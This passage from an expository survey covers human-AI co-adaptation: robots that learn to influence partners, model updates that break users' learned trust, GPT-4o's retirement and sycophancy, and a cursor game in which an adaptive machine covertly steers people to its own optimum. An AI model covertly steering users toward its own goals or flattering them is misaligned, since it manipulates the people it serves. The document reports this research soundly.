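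People also need to know the robot's reasons, but HERB never tells its partner about the sensor. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a related approach in which a robot may fail on purpose early so that the person learns what it cannot do. This gives the person information about the task instead of only resistance, though a spoken explanation might take less effort when the robot can give one.

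Finally, nobody carried the table more than four times. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* reports that pairs of people work better together once they know each other, and these sessions were probably too short to show that effect. Nobody held a real table either, and physical contact may restrict adaptation in ways that clicking a button does not. *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* identifies one such limit.

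### RILI: partners who change how they react

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, drop the assumption that one fixed number describes how a person adapts. Their algorithm, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), distinguishes what a partner does in one interaction from the rule by which the partner decides what to do in the next:

*z<sup>i+1</sup>* = *f<sub>p</sub>*(*z<sup>i</sup>*, *τ<sup>i</sup>*)

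Here *z<sup>i</sup>* is the partner's strategy in interaction *i*, *τ<sup>i</sup>* is what happened in that interaction, and *f<sub>p</sub>* is the rule that partner *p* currently follows. Suppose a person and a robot each add a block to their own tower, and the robot earns more for matching the person's block. The person's strategy might be "take the red block", and their rule might be "take the block the robot took last time" or, if they are competitive, "take the block furthest from that one".

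RILI observes only the robot's own positions, movements and rewards, not the strategy or the rule. One neural network condenses each interaction into a list of numbers that represents the strategy. Another condenses the last four strategies into a list that represents the rule, and a third uses this information to predict the next strategy. These networks are trained using a fourth network, which reconstructs the robot's rewards from the strategy numbers. The strategy numbers therefore have to capture whatever the partner did that affected those rewards.

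The robot then uses reinforcement learning to find which actions bring the most reward over many interactions. If its current action affects the partner's next strategy, it can learn to steer the partner without anyone programming it to do so. In a simulated chase, the partner hid on a circle and moved clockwise if the robot finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. RILI learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside, which kept the partner trapped near the robot's starting point. The partner was trying to escape, so this kind of influence doesn't always benefit the partner.

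### When partners change faster

In the main simulations of the chase, the partner's rule had a 1% chance of changing after each interaction, and RILI performed almost as well as an ideal robot that could see the partner's strategy. It still came close when the chance was 5%, but its performance fell as changes became more frequent and was clearly worse at 20%. The other learning methods declined too, and RILI remained ahead of them.

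The algorithm's memory helps explain the decline. RILI infers a partner's rule from four interactions. If the rule changes with probability *c* after each one, the chance that it stays the same through four possible changes is (1 − *c*)<sup>4</sup>. This is 96% when *c* is 1%, 81% when it is 5% and 41% when it is 20%. At the fastest rate, RILI often combines evidence about two different rules. With a shorter memory, it would discard evidence about the old rule sooner, but it would have less evidence to identify the new one.

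Parekh and Losey also tested RILI with people. In a virtual game of tag, 22 participants tried to evade a robot that started with no experience. RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI, an earlier algorithm that assumes every partner follows the same rule. However, the robot needed many rounds to learn, and each algorithm played 15,000 in total.

For the tower task, they therefore trained the robot with simulated partners first. Eleven people then played 30 rounds with each algorithm. For ten of them, RILI matched more of their blocks than LILI did. LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time, a safe guess for a robot that cannot predict its partner. But the researchers had asked participants to pick a pattern and stick to it. The study therefore shows that RILI can cope with different people's rules, but gives little evidence about whether it can cope with one person whose rule keeps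 changing.

Parekh and Losey derive a guarantee for new partners as well. With costs on a scale from 0 to 1, the average cost with new partners exceeds the average measured with *N* earlier ones by at most

√[(*K* + ln(2√*N*/*δ*)) / 2*N*]

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. *K* measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates from their starting point. Even if *K* were zero, 40 partners and a *δ* of 5% would give a margin of 0.26, about a quarter of the whole scale. The guarantee also requires new partners to come from the same population as the earlier ones. That may not hold if, as in the hallway, people have learned from the robot's past behaviour how to treat it.

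NestRL (2026) does not need to reduce a partner's behaviour to a single *α*. ConventionPlay (2026) allows for a partner who is unable to follow, whereas HERB would treat that partner as unwilling.

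## Model updates that break what users have learned

HERB and the people who carried tables with it adapted to each other while they worked. A medical or office AI system can also change between uses, when a company replaces the model behind it. The system keeps its name but behaves differently. Experienced users may then make worse decisions even if the new model is more accurate, because they have learned where the old model makes mistakes and the new one may make them elsewhere.

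In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study cases where an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether to accept it. In their example, a doctor uses a model that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may accept bad advice about them.

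### Fewer model errors, more team errors

Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients. The old model is right about 90 of them, and all 10 of its errors are among the 20 patients who live alone. She has noticed this, so she judges those 20 herself and gets 18 right. She accepts the model's advice on everyone else. The new model is right about 95 patients, but all 5 of its errors are about elderly patients who live with their families.

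| Patients | What the doctor does | Old model's errors | Team's errors before | New model's errors | Team's errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 living alone | Decides herself | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 elderly, living with family | Accepts the advice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 others | Accepts the advice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The updated model makes half as many errors, but the team makes more than three times as many as before. The model's improvement doesn't help the team because it is on patients for whom the doctor ignores the model. The new errors are on patients for whom she has stopped checking it, so she doesn't catch them.

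If she learned the new pattern, she could judge the 10 elderly patients herself and accept the advice on the other 90. At her usual error rate, she would make one error, which is better than before the update. But she can learn the pattern only from wrong decisions, and she may not discover those until weeks after a patient goes home. A user whose brain-machine interface gets a new decoder overnight has a similar problem, but can see immediately when the cursor misses.

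### Backward compatibility and how to train for it

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that rely on the updated component still work. Bansal and colleagues apply this idea to what users have learned. Let *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) be the old model's recommendation in case *x* and *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) the new model's. An update is locally compatible with a particular user if, in every case *x*,

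the user trusts the model on *x* and *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is correct ⇒ *h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) is correct

An update is globally compatible if *h*<sub>2</sub> is correct wherever *h*<sub>1</sub> was, whether or not the user trusted it. This is a stricter condition, but developers can check it without knowing what each user believes. Few updates meet it fully, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score:

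*C*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

The update in the doctor's example scores 85/90, or 94%, but the score doesn't depend on which patients the new errors involve. If all five had involved patients who live alone, the score would have been the same, and the team would still have made only 2 errors because the doctor judges those patients herself.

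Ordinary training does nothing to avoid new errors. It minimises a loss, *L*, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer, regardless of what the previous model did. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

*L<sub>c</sub>* = *L* + *λD*

*D* equals *L* in cases the old model got right and zero in all others. The developer chooses *λ*, the weight of the penalty. When *λ* is 1, an error counts double if the old model got that case right.

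Suppose the developer can choose between the doctor's new model, whose 5 errors are all new, and another with 7 errors that the old model also made. Ordinary training favours the first. If each error counts as 1 (the real loss also depends on the model's confidence), a *λ* of 1 counts new errors twice, so the first model totals 10 and the second 7. Training would then favour the second model. It is only 93% accurate, but the doctor's team would still make only 2 errors.

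### Marvin and the boxes

To test how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which paid participants decided whether boxes were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so participants couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, only which kinds of box Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which always found the right answer but earned nothing.

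Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Someone who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), while someone who knew exactly when to press "compute" would earn 3.2 cents per box (0.8 × 4).

After 75 of the 150 boxes, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, Marvin still made errors on the same kind of box. A second group received a compatible update, which narrowed the errors, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares. A third group received an update that introduced errors on boxes Marvin had previously got right.

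The compatible update improved team performance, but the incompatible one left teams worse off than with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their performance fell, then levelled off as participants learned the new pattern.

The payoffs help explain why the disruption was so costly. Suppose all the new errors occur on boxes where a participant used to trust the advice. If she doesn't change her habits, she presses "compute" for 20% of the boxes, accepts correct advice on 65% and accepts wrong advice on 15%. She averages 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per box. With no knowledge of when the advice is wrong, she could accept all of it and average 1 cent.

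Once she has learned the new pattern perfectly, she earns 3.4 cents per box, 0.2 cents more than before the update. Each box she judges by the old pattern costs her 3 cents, and she needs 15 boxes at the new rate to recover that loss. If she made five such mistakes, the game would end before she broke even. The result depends on the high penalty for mistakes, the small gain in accuracy and the short time left in the game. The same update might have raised her earnings in a longer game.

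Some evidence suggests that experienced users might be slow to notice an update. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions and estimated how well a teammate, either an AI system or another person, had done. Participants who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of 12 questions and slowly after that. But the teammate stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't show how people would react if it changed. *Understanding the Criticality of Human Adaptation when Designing Human-Centered AI Teammates* (Flathmann and McNeese) reports from an experiment with 60 people that users actively adapt even when their AI teammates change. The participants in the box game also adapted, but they lost money in the process.

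### What compatibility costs

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The models predicted whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a hospital patient would die. The table measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

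| Task | Type of model | First model | Second model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

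The second model was always more accurate, but it made many errors that the first had not. In the worst combination, it erred on 60% of the cases the first had got right. The first models were weak and their replacements were trained on 25 times as much data, so an update to a mature product may be less disruptive.

Increasing the penalty's weight, *λ*, at first made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a substantial loss. Bansal and colleagues also tried two penalties that pushed the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, one of them only where the old model had been right. Both did worse than the original penalty because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was unreliable.

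Developers could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues point out that this is difficult if updates are frequent or the changes are too complicated to summarise. Showing the model's confidence in each recommendation could also help, but only if that confidence is reliable.

### Old prompts, new model

Users of a generative model learn how to phrase their requests as well as when to trust the output. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much this phrasing matters when the model improves. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce a target image by writing prompts for an image generator. The analysis covers 1,893 participants, randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that rewrote their prompts without telling them. Each participant wrote at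 least ten prompts, and the most successful fifth earned a bonus.

The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using a neural network to measure how closely they resembled the target. Participants with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than those with DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote 24% longer prompts and reused more of their earlier wording.

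To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

The model alone accounted for 0.0084 of the gain, or 51%, and changes in what people wrote accounted for 0.0079, or 48% (the shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding). Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did not do significantly better than the old prompts when run on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail was useful only with a model that could act on it.

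Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of these choices. If *θ* is the AI model's capability, *s* the user's skill, *x* the user's effort and *k* the cost of each unit of effort, the quality of the result is 1 − *e*<sup>−*θsx*</sup>, and the best amount of effort is

*x*\* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

They write that the best effort increases with *θ*, but this is true only while *θs* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. For example, if *s* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, doubling *θ* from 0.5 to 1 reduces the best effort from 3.2 to 2.3, because a more capable model needs less help. Participants wrote longer prompts with the better model, so the formula probably misses part of what they learned, such as which details were worth including.

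On average, old prompts in the experiment worked better on DALL-E 3 than on the model they were written for, so the experiment does not show that prompts break when a model changes. A user who kept their old prompts would have gained from the update, but only about half as much as possible. No participant switched models, so those with DALL-E 3 had no old habits to unlearn. Jahani and colleagues suggest that people who tune their prompts closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next, but they did not test this. They cite Liang and colleagues (2024) and Meincke and colleagues (2025) for the claim that prompts can underperform or stop working with a new version.

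### When software rewrites the prompt

A company could try to spare users the relearning by adapting their prompts for them. DALL-E 3 did this by default, using GPT-4, a language model, which typically added detail to each prompt or restructured its wording. Participants whose prompts were rewritten still did better than those with DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of the gain from the new model.

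When GPT-4 rewrote prompts, it often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. This might help someone with only a vague idea of the picture they want, but these participants wanted to match a specific image. Hidden rewriting could also make it harder to learn from mistakes. If a user adds "on the left" and GPT-4 also changes the lighting, she can't tell which change affected the result. The comparison probably understates the effect of rewriting, because the researchers could not suppress it completely in the other DALL-E 3 group.

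### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, twice

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and several others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that, with web search, GPT-5's answers to typical questions were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On a test designed to provoke sycophantic replies, which agree with or flatter users regardless of the truth, the share of such replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%.

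Users of the app had no transition period. Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in the nearest equivalent. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface (API) could keep using the old models.

Many users protested. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August, it was available by default to all paying users, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

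On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only to paying users and did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of all users or only of paying ones. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom assistants until 3 April, and it remained available through the API.

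Some of the early complaints may have had little to do with what users had learned. GPT-5 used a router to choose a faster or slower model for each request. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the router had failed for part of the launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Even a working router makes it harder for users to learn where a system makes mistakes, because similar questions may go to different models. Users can influence the choice with phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI also trains the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models. A phrase that reliably gets a careful answer today may therefore work differently after the next update.

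### Habit, preference and attachment

OpenAI says some subscribers wanted GPT-4o back because they needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation to another model, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. Only the first reason is clearly about what they had learned. One way to separate the two is to ask which model a person would choose after equal practice with both. She prefers GPT-4o if she would still choose it, but the difficulty is habit if she would choose GPT-5 and currently works badly with it because her prompts and routines suit GPT-4o.

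People who have learned to work with one model can have a good reason to resist a better one. Suppose GPT-4o saves a user 30 minutes a day, while GPT-5 would save her only 15 minutes a day for the first 10 days, while she relearns, and 35 after that. In those 10 days she would save 150 fewer minutes than with GPT-4o, and she would need another 30 days to make them up. If the company replaced GPT-5 before then and she had to start again, she would have been better off if it had kept GPT-4o throughout.

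Some people were also attached to GPT-4o itself. Altman wrote that this attachment seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technology. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that he also called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people's workflows depended on. Keeping both models available for a while gives people time to change their habits, and style settings may satisfy a preference for warmth, but neither would necessarily help someone who regards GPT-4o as a companion.

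These reasons often overlap. One user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance", and said the change affected their ability to work the way they were used to. The public complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they cannot show how common each reason was or how much anyone's work suffered.

The protest nevertheless limited what OpenAI could change. The company had withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, and it acknowledged when launching GPT-5 that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. Less than a week later, Altman promised to make GPT-5 warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported. OpenAI says that user feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but if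 users have come to value being agreed with, a developer that makes the model less sycophantic will disappoint them even if it gives plenty of notice.

Backward compatibility as Bansal and colleagues define it would not resolve this conflict, because their penalty protects correct recommendations, and a tone of voice is neither correct nor incorrect. If a developer extended the penalty to cover changes to anything users had grown used to, it would preserve flattery along with useful behaviour.

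Users' habits and attachments delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list longer notice periods for two later retirements, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. But a developer can give notice only of changes it knows it is making. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in its "Extended" setting, and it restored the earlier level on 4 February. Until then, people who had learned to choose "Extended" for difficult questions got less reasoning under the same label.

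## A cursor game in which the machine steers the person

OpenAI and the users who missed GPT-4o wanted partly different things from the same product. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reduces this kind of conflict to a very simple game. A person moves a cursor left or right to make a black bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depends on the cursor's position and on a number that a machine controls and the person never sees. The machine sets that number to minimise its own cost function.

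Let *h* be the cursor's position, from −1 at the left edge of the window to 1 at the right, and let *m* be the machine's hidden action. The person's cost is

*c<sub>H</sub>*(*h*, *m*) = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

and the machine's is

*c<sub>M</sub>*(*h*, *m*) = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The bar's height is the square root of *c<sub>H</sub>*, which makes small differences easier to see. The person's cost is zero at *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine's is zero when both numbers are 0. Each side controls only one of the two numbers, so neither can reach its preferred point on its own.

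### Two places where play can settle

To find the ordinary kind of equilibrium, known as a Nash equilibrium, treat the other side's action as fixed. For the person, the slope of *c<sub>H</sub>* with respect to *h* must be zero:

*h* − *m*/3 + 2/15 = 0, so *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15

For the machine, the slope of *c<sub>M</sub>* with respect to *m* must be zero:

*m* − *h* = 0, so *m* = *h*

Both conditions hold only at (−0.2, −0.2), where the person's cost is 0.144.

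In a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, she takes into account that *m* will end up equal to *h*. Putting *m* = *h* into her cost gives

*c<sub>H</sub>*(*h*, *h*) = (2/5)*h*² − (4/25)*h* + 12/125

which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. The human-led Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore (0.2, 0.2), and her cost there is only 0.080.

The two results differ because she assumes different things about the machine. Suppose she is at the Nash point and moves from −0.2 to −0.1. Her cost rises from 0.144 to 0.149 if the machine stays where it is, but falls to 0.116 if it follows her.

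### A faster machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, 20 people recruited online each played 14 trials of 40 seconds. The machine updated its action 60 times a second by moving it some fraction *α* of the way towards the cursor:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *m* − *α*(*m* − *h*)

This is gradient descent, a standard way to minimise a function by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers it. The researchers tried seven values of *α*, the machine's learning rate, in random order. At *α* = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and at *α* = 1 it copied the cursor immediately. The researchers randomly swapped left and right between trials to stop people memorising a good position.

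As *α* rose, play moved from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point, and the person's cost fell. At the slowest setting, people's positions did not differ significantly from the Nash value (*p* = 0.20), and at the fastest they did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg value (*p* = 0.49).

The machine's speed matters because people learn from what the bar does after they move. At *α* = 0.003, the machine takes about four seconds to close half the gap to the cursor. Someone who moves right from the Nash point sees the bar grow and will probably go back before the machine has caught up. At *α* = 0.3, the machine closes half the gap in about a thirtieth of a second, so the same move seems to shrink the bar at once. The person can take advantage of the machine's response without knowing that the machine exists.

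The shift in the resting point is also evidence about how people adapt. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who followed the slope of *c<sub>H</sub>* with *m* held fixed would come to rest at the same point at any machine speed. Their simulated person reproduces the shift by making a small test move, letting the machine respond and then comparing costs.

The evidence from the slowest machine is less impressive than it sounds, because that machine did not adapt. The researchers had fixed it at its Nash action, so the person only had to find the best reply.

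*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people. If a bank keeps the same lending rule for years, applicants adapt to it, so the bank leads. If a platform updates its algorithm much faster than its users change their behaviour, the users lead, because they can choose their behaviour with the platform's reaction in mind. The paper cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

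They also show that in some settings both sides do better when the people lead. In the cursor game, the machine's cost is 0.02 at both equilibria, so its speed helps the person without raising its own cost. With brain-machine interfaces, the worry was that a fast decoder might keep the pair from ever settling, whereas here the machine's speed determines where they settle.

### A machine that estimates the person's reactions

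A second group of 20 people played 20 trials of 20 seconds against a machine that followed the rule *m* = *Lh*. The slope *L* is how far the machine moves for each unit the cursor moves, and it stayed the same within a trial. It began at 1, so the machine copied the cursor.

The trials came in pairs. In one trial the machine used its rule, and in the other it added a small constant to its action. It then compared the person's typical positions, *h* and *h*′, with its own, *m* and *m*′, to estimate how the person reacts:

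*R* = (*h*′ − *h*) / (*m*′ − *m*)

If the person moves by *R* whenever the machine moves by 1, the machine's cost is lowest when (*m* − *h*) + *R*(2*h* − *m*) = 0. This gives a new slope:

*L*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − 2*R*) / (1 − *R*)

When *L* is 1, a person who responds optimally has an *R* of −0.2, so the machine raises *L* to 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. The person then reacts differently, and the machine estimates *R* again. In theory, the process settles at an *L* of about 1.35 and an *R* of about −0.54, with play at (0.276, 0.373). Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, in which each party's conjecture about how the other will react is correct and each acts optimally given that conjecture.

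After ten rounds of estimation, people's reactions and the machine's rule were close to the predicted values. The positions had clearly moved away from the Stackelberg point but still differed significantly from the prediction (*p* = 0.02).

The person gained from this, while the machine's cost roughly doubled in theory, from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine does worse with an accurate partner model than it would by simply copying the cursor, because the model describes how the person reacts to a change in the machine's action, but the machine uses it to change its rule. At the first update, the machine's calculation implies that its cost will fall slightly, to 0.0195. But a steeper rule also rewards the person for moving further right, because the machine now moves further too. Once the person has adjusted, the machine's cost is 0.0305. The machine then repeats the mistake with a new estimate.

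### A machine that adjusts its own rule

For the last experiment, with another 20 people, the researchers removed the estimate of the person's reactions. The machine again started with *m* = *h* and played its trials in pairs, but this time it used a slightly steeper slope in one trial of each pair. It compared its own cost in the two trials and moved the slope in whichever direction lowered that cost:

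*L*<sub>new</sub> = *L* − 2 × (change in machine's cost) / (change in slope)

Suppose the machine tries a slope of 1.1 instead of 1. The person's best position moves from 0.200 to 0.228, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.026. The machine therefore lowers the slope to about 0.88, which moves the person's best position down to 0.16.

For any slope, the person's best position is

*h* = (22*L* − 10) / (35*L*² − 50*L* + 75)

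This is 0 when *L* = 5/11. The machine's action is then also 0, and its cost is 0, the lowest possible. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a rule instead of an action. An employer who pays commission similarly decides how pay depends on sales and lets the salespeople decide how hard to work.

Entering each point into the cost formulas gives the following costs, which are arithmetic and not measurements:

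| Outcome | Cursor and machine | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | (0.276, 0.373) | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | (0, 0) | 0.096 | 0 |

Steering raised the person's cost by a fifth compared with a machine that copied the cursor. The bar would have been only about 10% taller, because its height shows the square root of the cost. The person was still better off than with a machine that stayed at −0.2.

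Play moved close to (0, 0). After ten updates, neither people's positions (*p* = 0.07) nor the machine's cost (*p* = 0.07) differed significantly from the predicted values, although the slope had not quite reached 5/11 (*p* = 0.01).

These tests are weaker evidence than they look, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference and this sample may have been smaller than stated. In a test of this kind, the *t*-statistic equals the effect size multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. For the final positions, Chasnov and colleagues report a *t* of 2.1 and an effect size of 0.7, which implies about nine observations instead of 20. Their other figures for this experiment imply the same number. Either the tests used data from fewer than half the participants or the table contains an error.

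The variations they ran make the main result more credible. Play moved to the machine's optimum again when the machine started with a slope of 0 (20 people), and when the researchers gave it nine different optima in turn (18 people). They also repeated all three experiments with a differently shaped cost for the person, taken from economics:

*c<sub>H</sub>* = 1 − 2(1 − *h*)<sup>0.175</sup>(*h* + 1.1*m*)<sup>0.5</sup>

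With 20 people in each, play moved towards the predicted equilibria as before.

### Why responding optimally didn't help

The person could choose the best position under the machine's rule, but the machine chose the rule. At *h* = 0, moving the cursor right adds 2/15 to the person's cost for each unit of movement, before counting the machine's response. That response reduces the cost by 22/75 for each unit the machine moves. With a slope of 5/11, the two effects cancel exactly:

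2/15 − (22/75) × (5/11) = 0

The bar then grows whichever way the person moves. Someone who goes back to 0.2, the best position when the machine copied the cursor, now has a cost of 0.112 instead of 0.096. The person's best choice is to stay at 0, which is also what the machine's designers wanted.

The machine relied on people responding well, because it learned from how they moved when it changed the slope. If a person had stayed at 0.2 in every trial, the machine's cost would have been lowest with a slope close to 1. It would have kept nearly copying the cursor, and the person's cost would have stayed near 0.080. One participant in the first experiment complained that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still".

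Resisting later would have been harder. If the slope had already fallen to 5/11, a person who went back to 0.2 and stayed there would have had a higher cost than at 0 for eight or nine updates, nearly the length of the experiment. Resisting would also be useless if the machine fitted a single rule to thousands of people, because one person's refusal would barely change the average.

Concealing what they wanted would not have helped people either, because the machine steered them without estimating their cost function, *c<sub>H</sub>*. It calculated its own cost from the cursor's position and its own action. Other controllers do estimate a person's cost function. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten participants did a tracking task, and the controller's estimate of how much they cared about position levelled off within about 15 seconds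 of active tracking.

The machine did need its designers to supply the target. Every rule it tried passed through (0, 0), which left only the slope to learn. Its action *m* also had to affect the bar, because otherwise no slope could have changed what the person did.

### More dimensions and more information

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all three of the original researchers, repeated the experiment on the machine's speed with cursors that could also move up and down. They tested three versions of the game, with 30 people in each, and again found that play moved from the Nash point towards the Stackelberg point as the machine got faster. This time the slow machines included one that did adapt (*α* = 0.001), and people still ended up near the Nash point.

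The machine's cost was lowest at an intermediate speed (*α* = 0.01), where play passed close to the machine's optimum on the way between the two equilibria. So even a machine that uses plain gradient descent can steer a person to its own advantage if someone picks its speed for that purpose.

Isa and colleagues then gave 30 other people more information by showing the cost at nearby positions as a grid of shaded dots around the cursor. Play moved back towards the Nash point, which was worse for the person, probably because the dots showed costs for the machine's current action and so were accurate only if the machine didn't change its action. In the original game, a person at (0.2, 0.2) with a wide enough grid would see that moving to −0.07 should cut the cost from 0.080 to 0.044. But if the machine followed, the cost would be 0.108.

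The difference in recording rates is another possible explanation. The researchers recorded data 60 times a second with the plain display but only 24 times a second with the dots. If the machine updated once per recording, as their description of the algorithm suggests, it was 2.5 times slower with the dots at the same nominal *α*, which alone would push play towards the Nash point.

They also simulated a game in which the person controlled 64 numbers and the machine 128, and speed had the same effect. The simulation does not show that a machine could learn a steering rule that large. A linear rule connecting 64 numbers to 128 has 8,192 slopes, and testing each in a separate 20-second trial would take more than 45 hours. A company could spread the tests over many users, or vary many slopes at once and accept noisier estimates.

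### People with something at stake

The participants had no goals of their own in this game. They received a fixed $2 however the bar changed, and the researchers chose the function they were to minimise. That function also stayed the same throughout, whereas a recommender system may change what its users want.

Outside the laboratory, people may also refuse to respond optimally if they think they are being exploited. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched people with either a generous co-player or an extortionate one that claimed an excessive share of any gain from cooperating. The extortioners did better than every person they faced. But people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this reduced their own earnings, and the extortioners earned less than the generous co-players. People in the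 cursor game could see neither the machine's action nor its cost, so they had little chance to notice anything unfair.

Steering may also wear off over periods longer than the cursor experiments, which lasted 10 to 14 minutes each. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a common game-theoretic method for influencing people became less effective over repeated interactions, as people learned to anticipate the robot. Robots designed to be harder to anticipate kept their influence better, so hiding the machine's action in the cursor game may have made steering easier. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports the same decline in online and in-person studies, and attributes it to robots that assume people will always react the same way.

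The cursor machine doesn't make quite that assumption, because it remeasures the effect of its rule after every pair of trials. If people changed their reactions slowly, it could follow them. It would have more trouble with someone who worked out what it was doing and stayed at 0.2 on purpose.

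## Recommender systems that change what their users want

In the cursor game, the machine influenced what people did, but the researchers set the people's goal. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, can also affect what the person likes. Suppose Maya watches a bit of everything on a video site. The site shows her two chess videos, she clicks on one, and the site shows her more. After a few weeks, she knows the leading players and cares who wins, so she clicks on chess videos more often than she would have at the start. When the site retrains its model on her clicks, the model predicts a stronger interest in chess, and the site shows her even more chess videos.

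A recommender model's predictions may stay accurate while the site changes what a user wants, which makes the change hard to notice. The user's clicks cannot show whether the site found an interest she already had or created a new one.

### A model that changes its own training data

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank may charge a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They also mention recommendations, which shape preferences and therefore what people consume.

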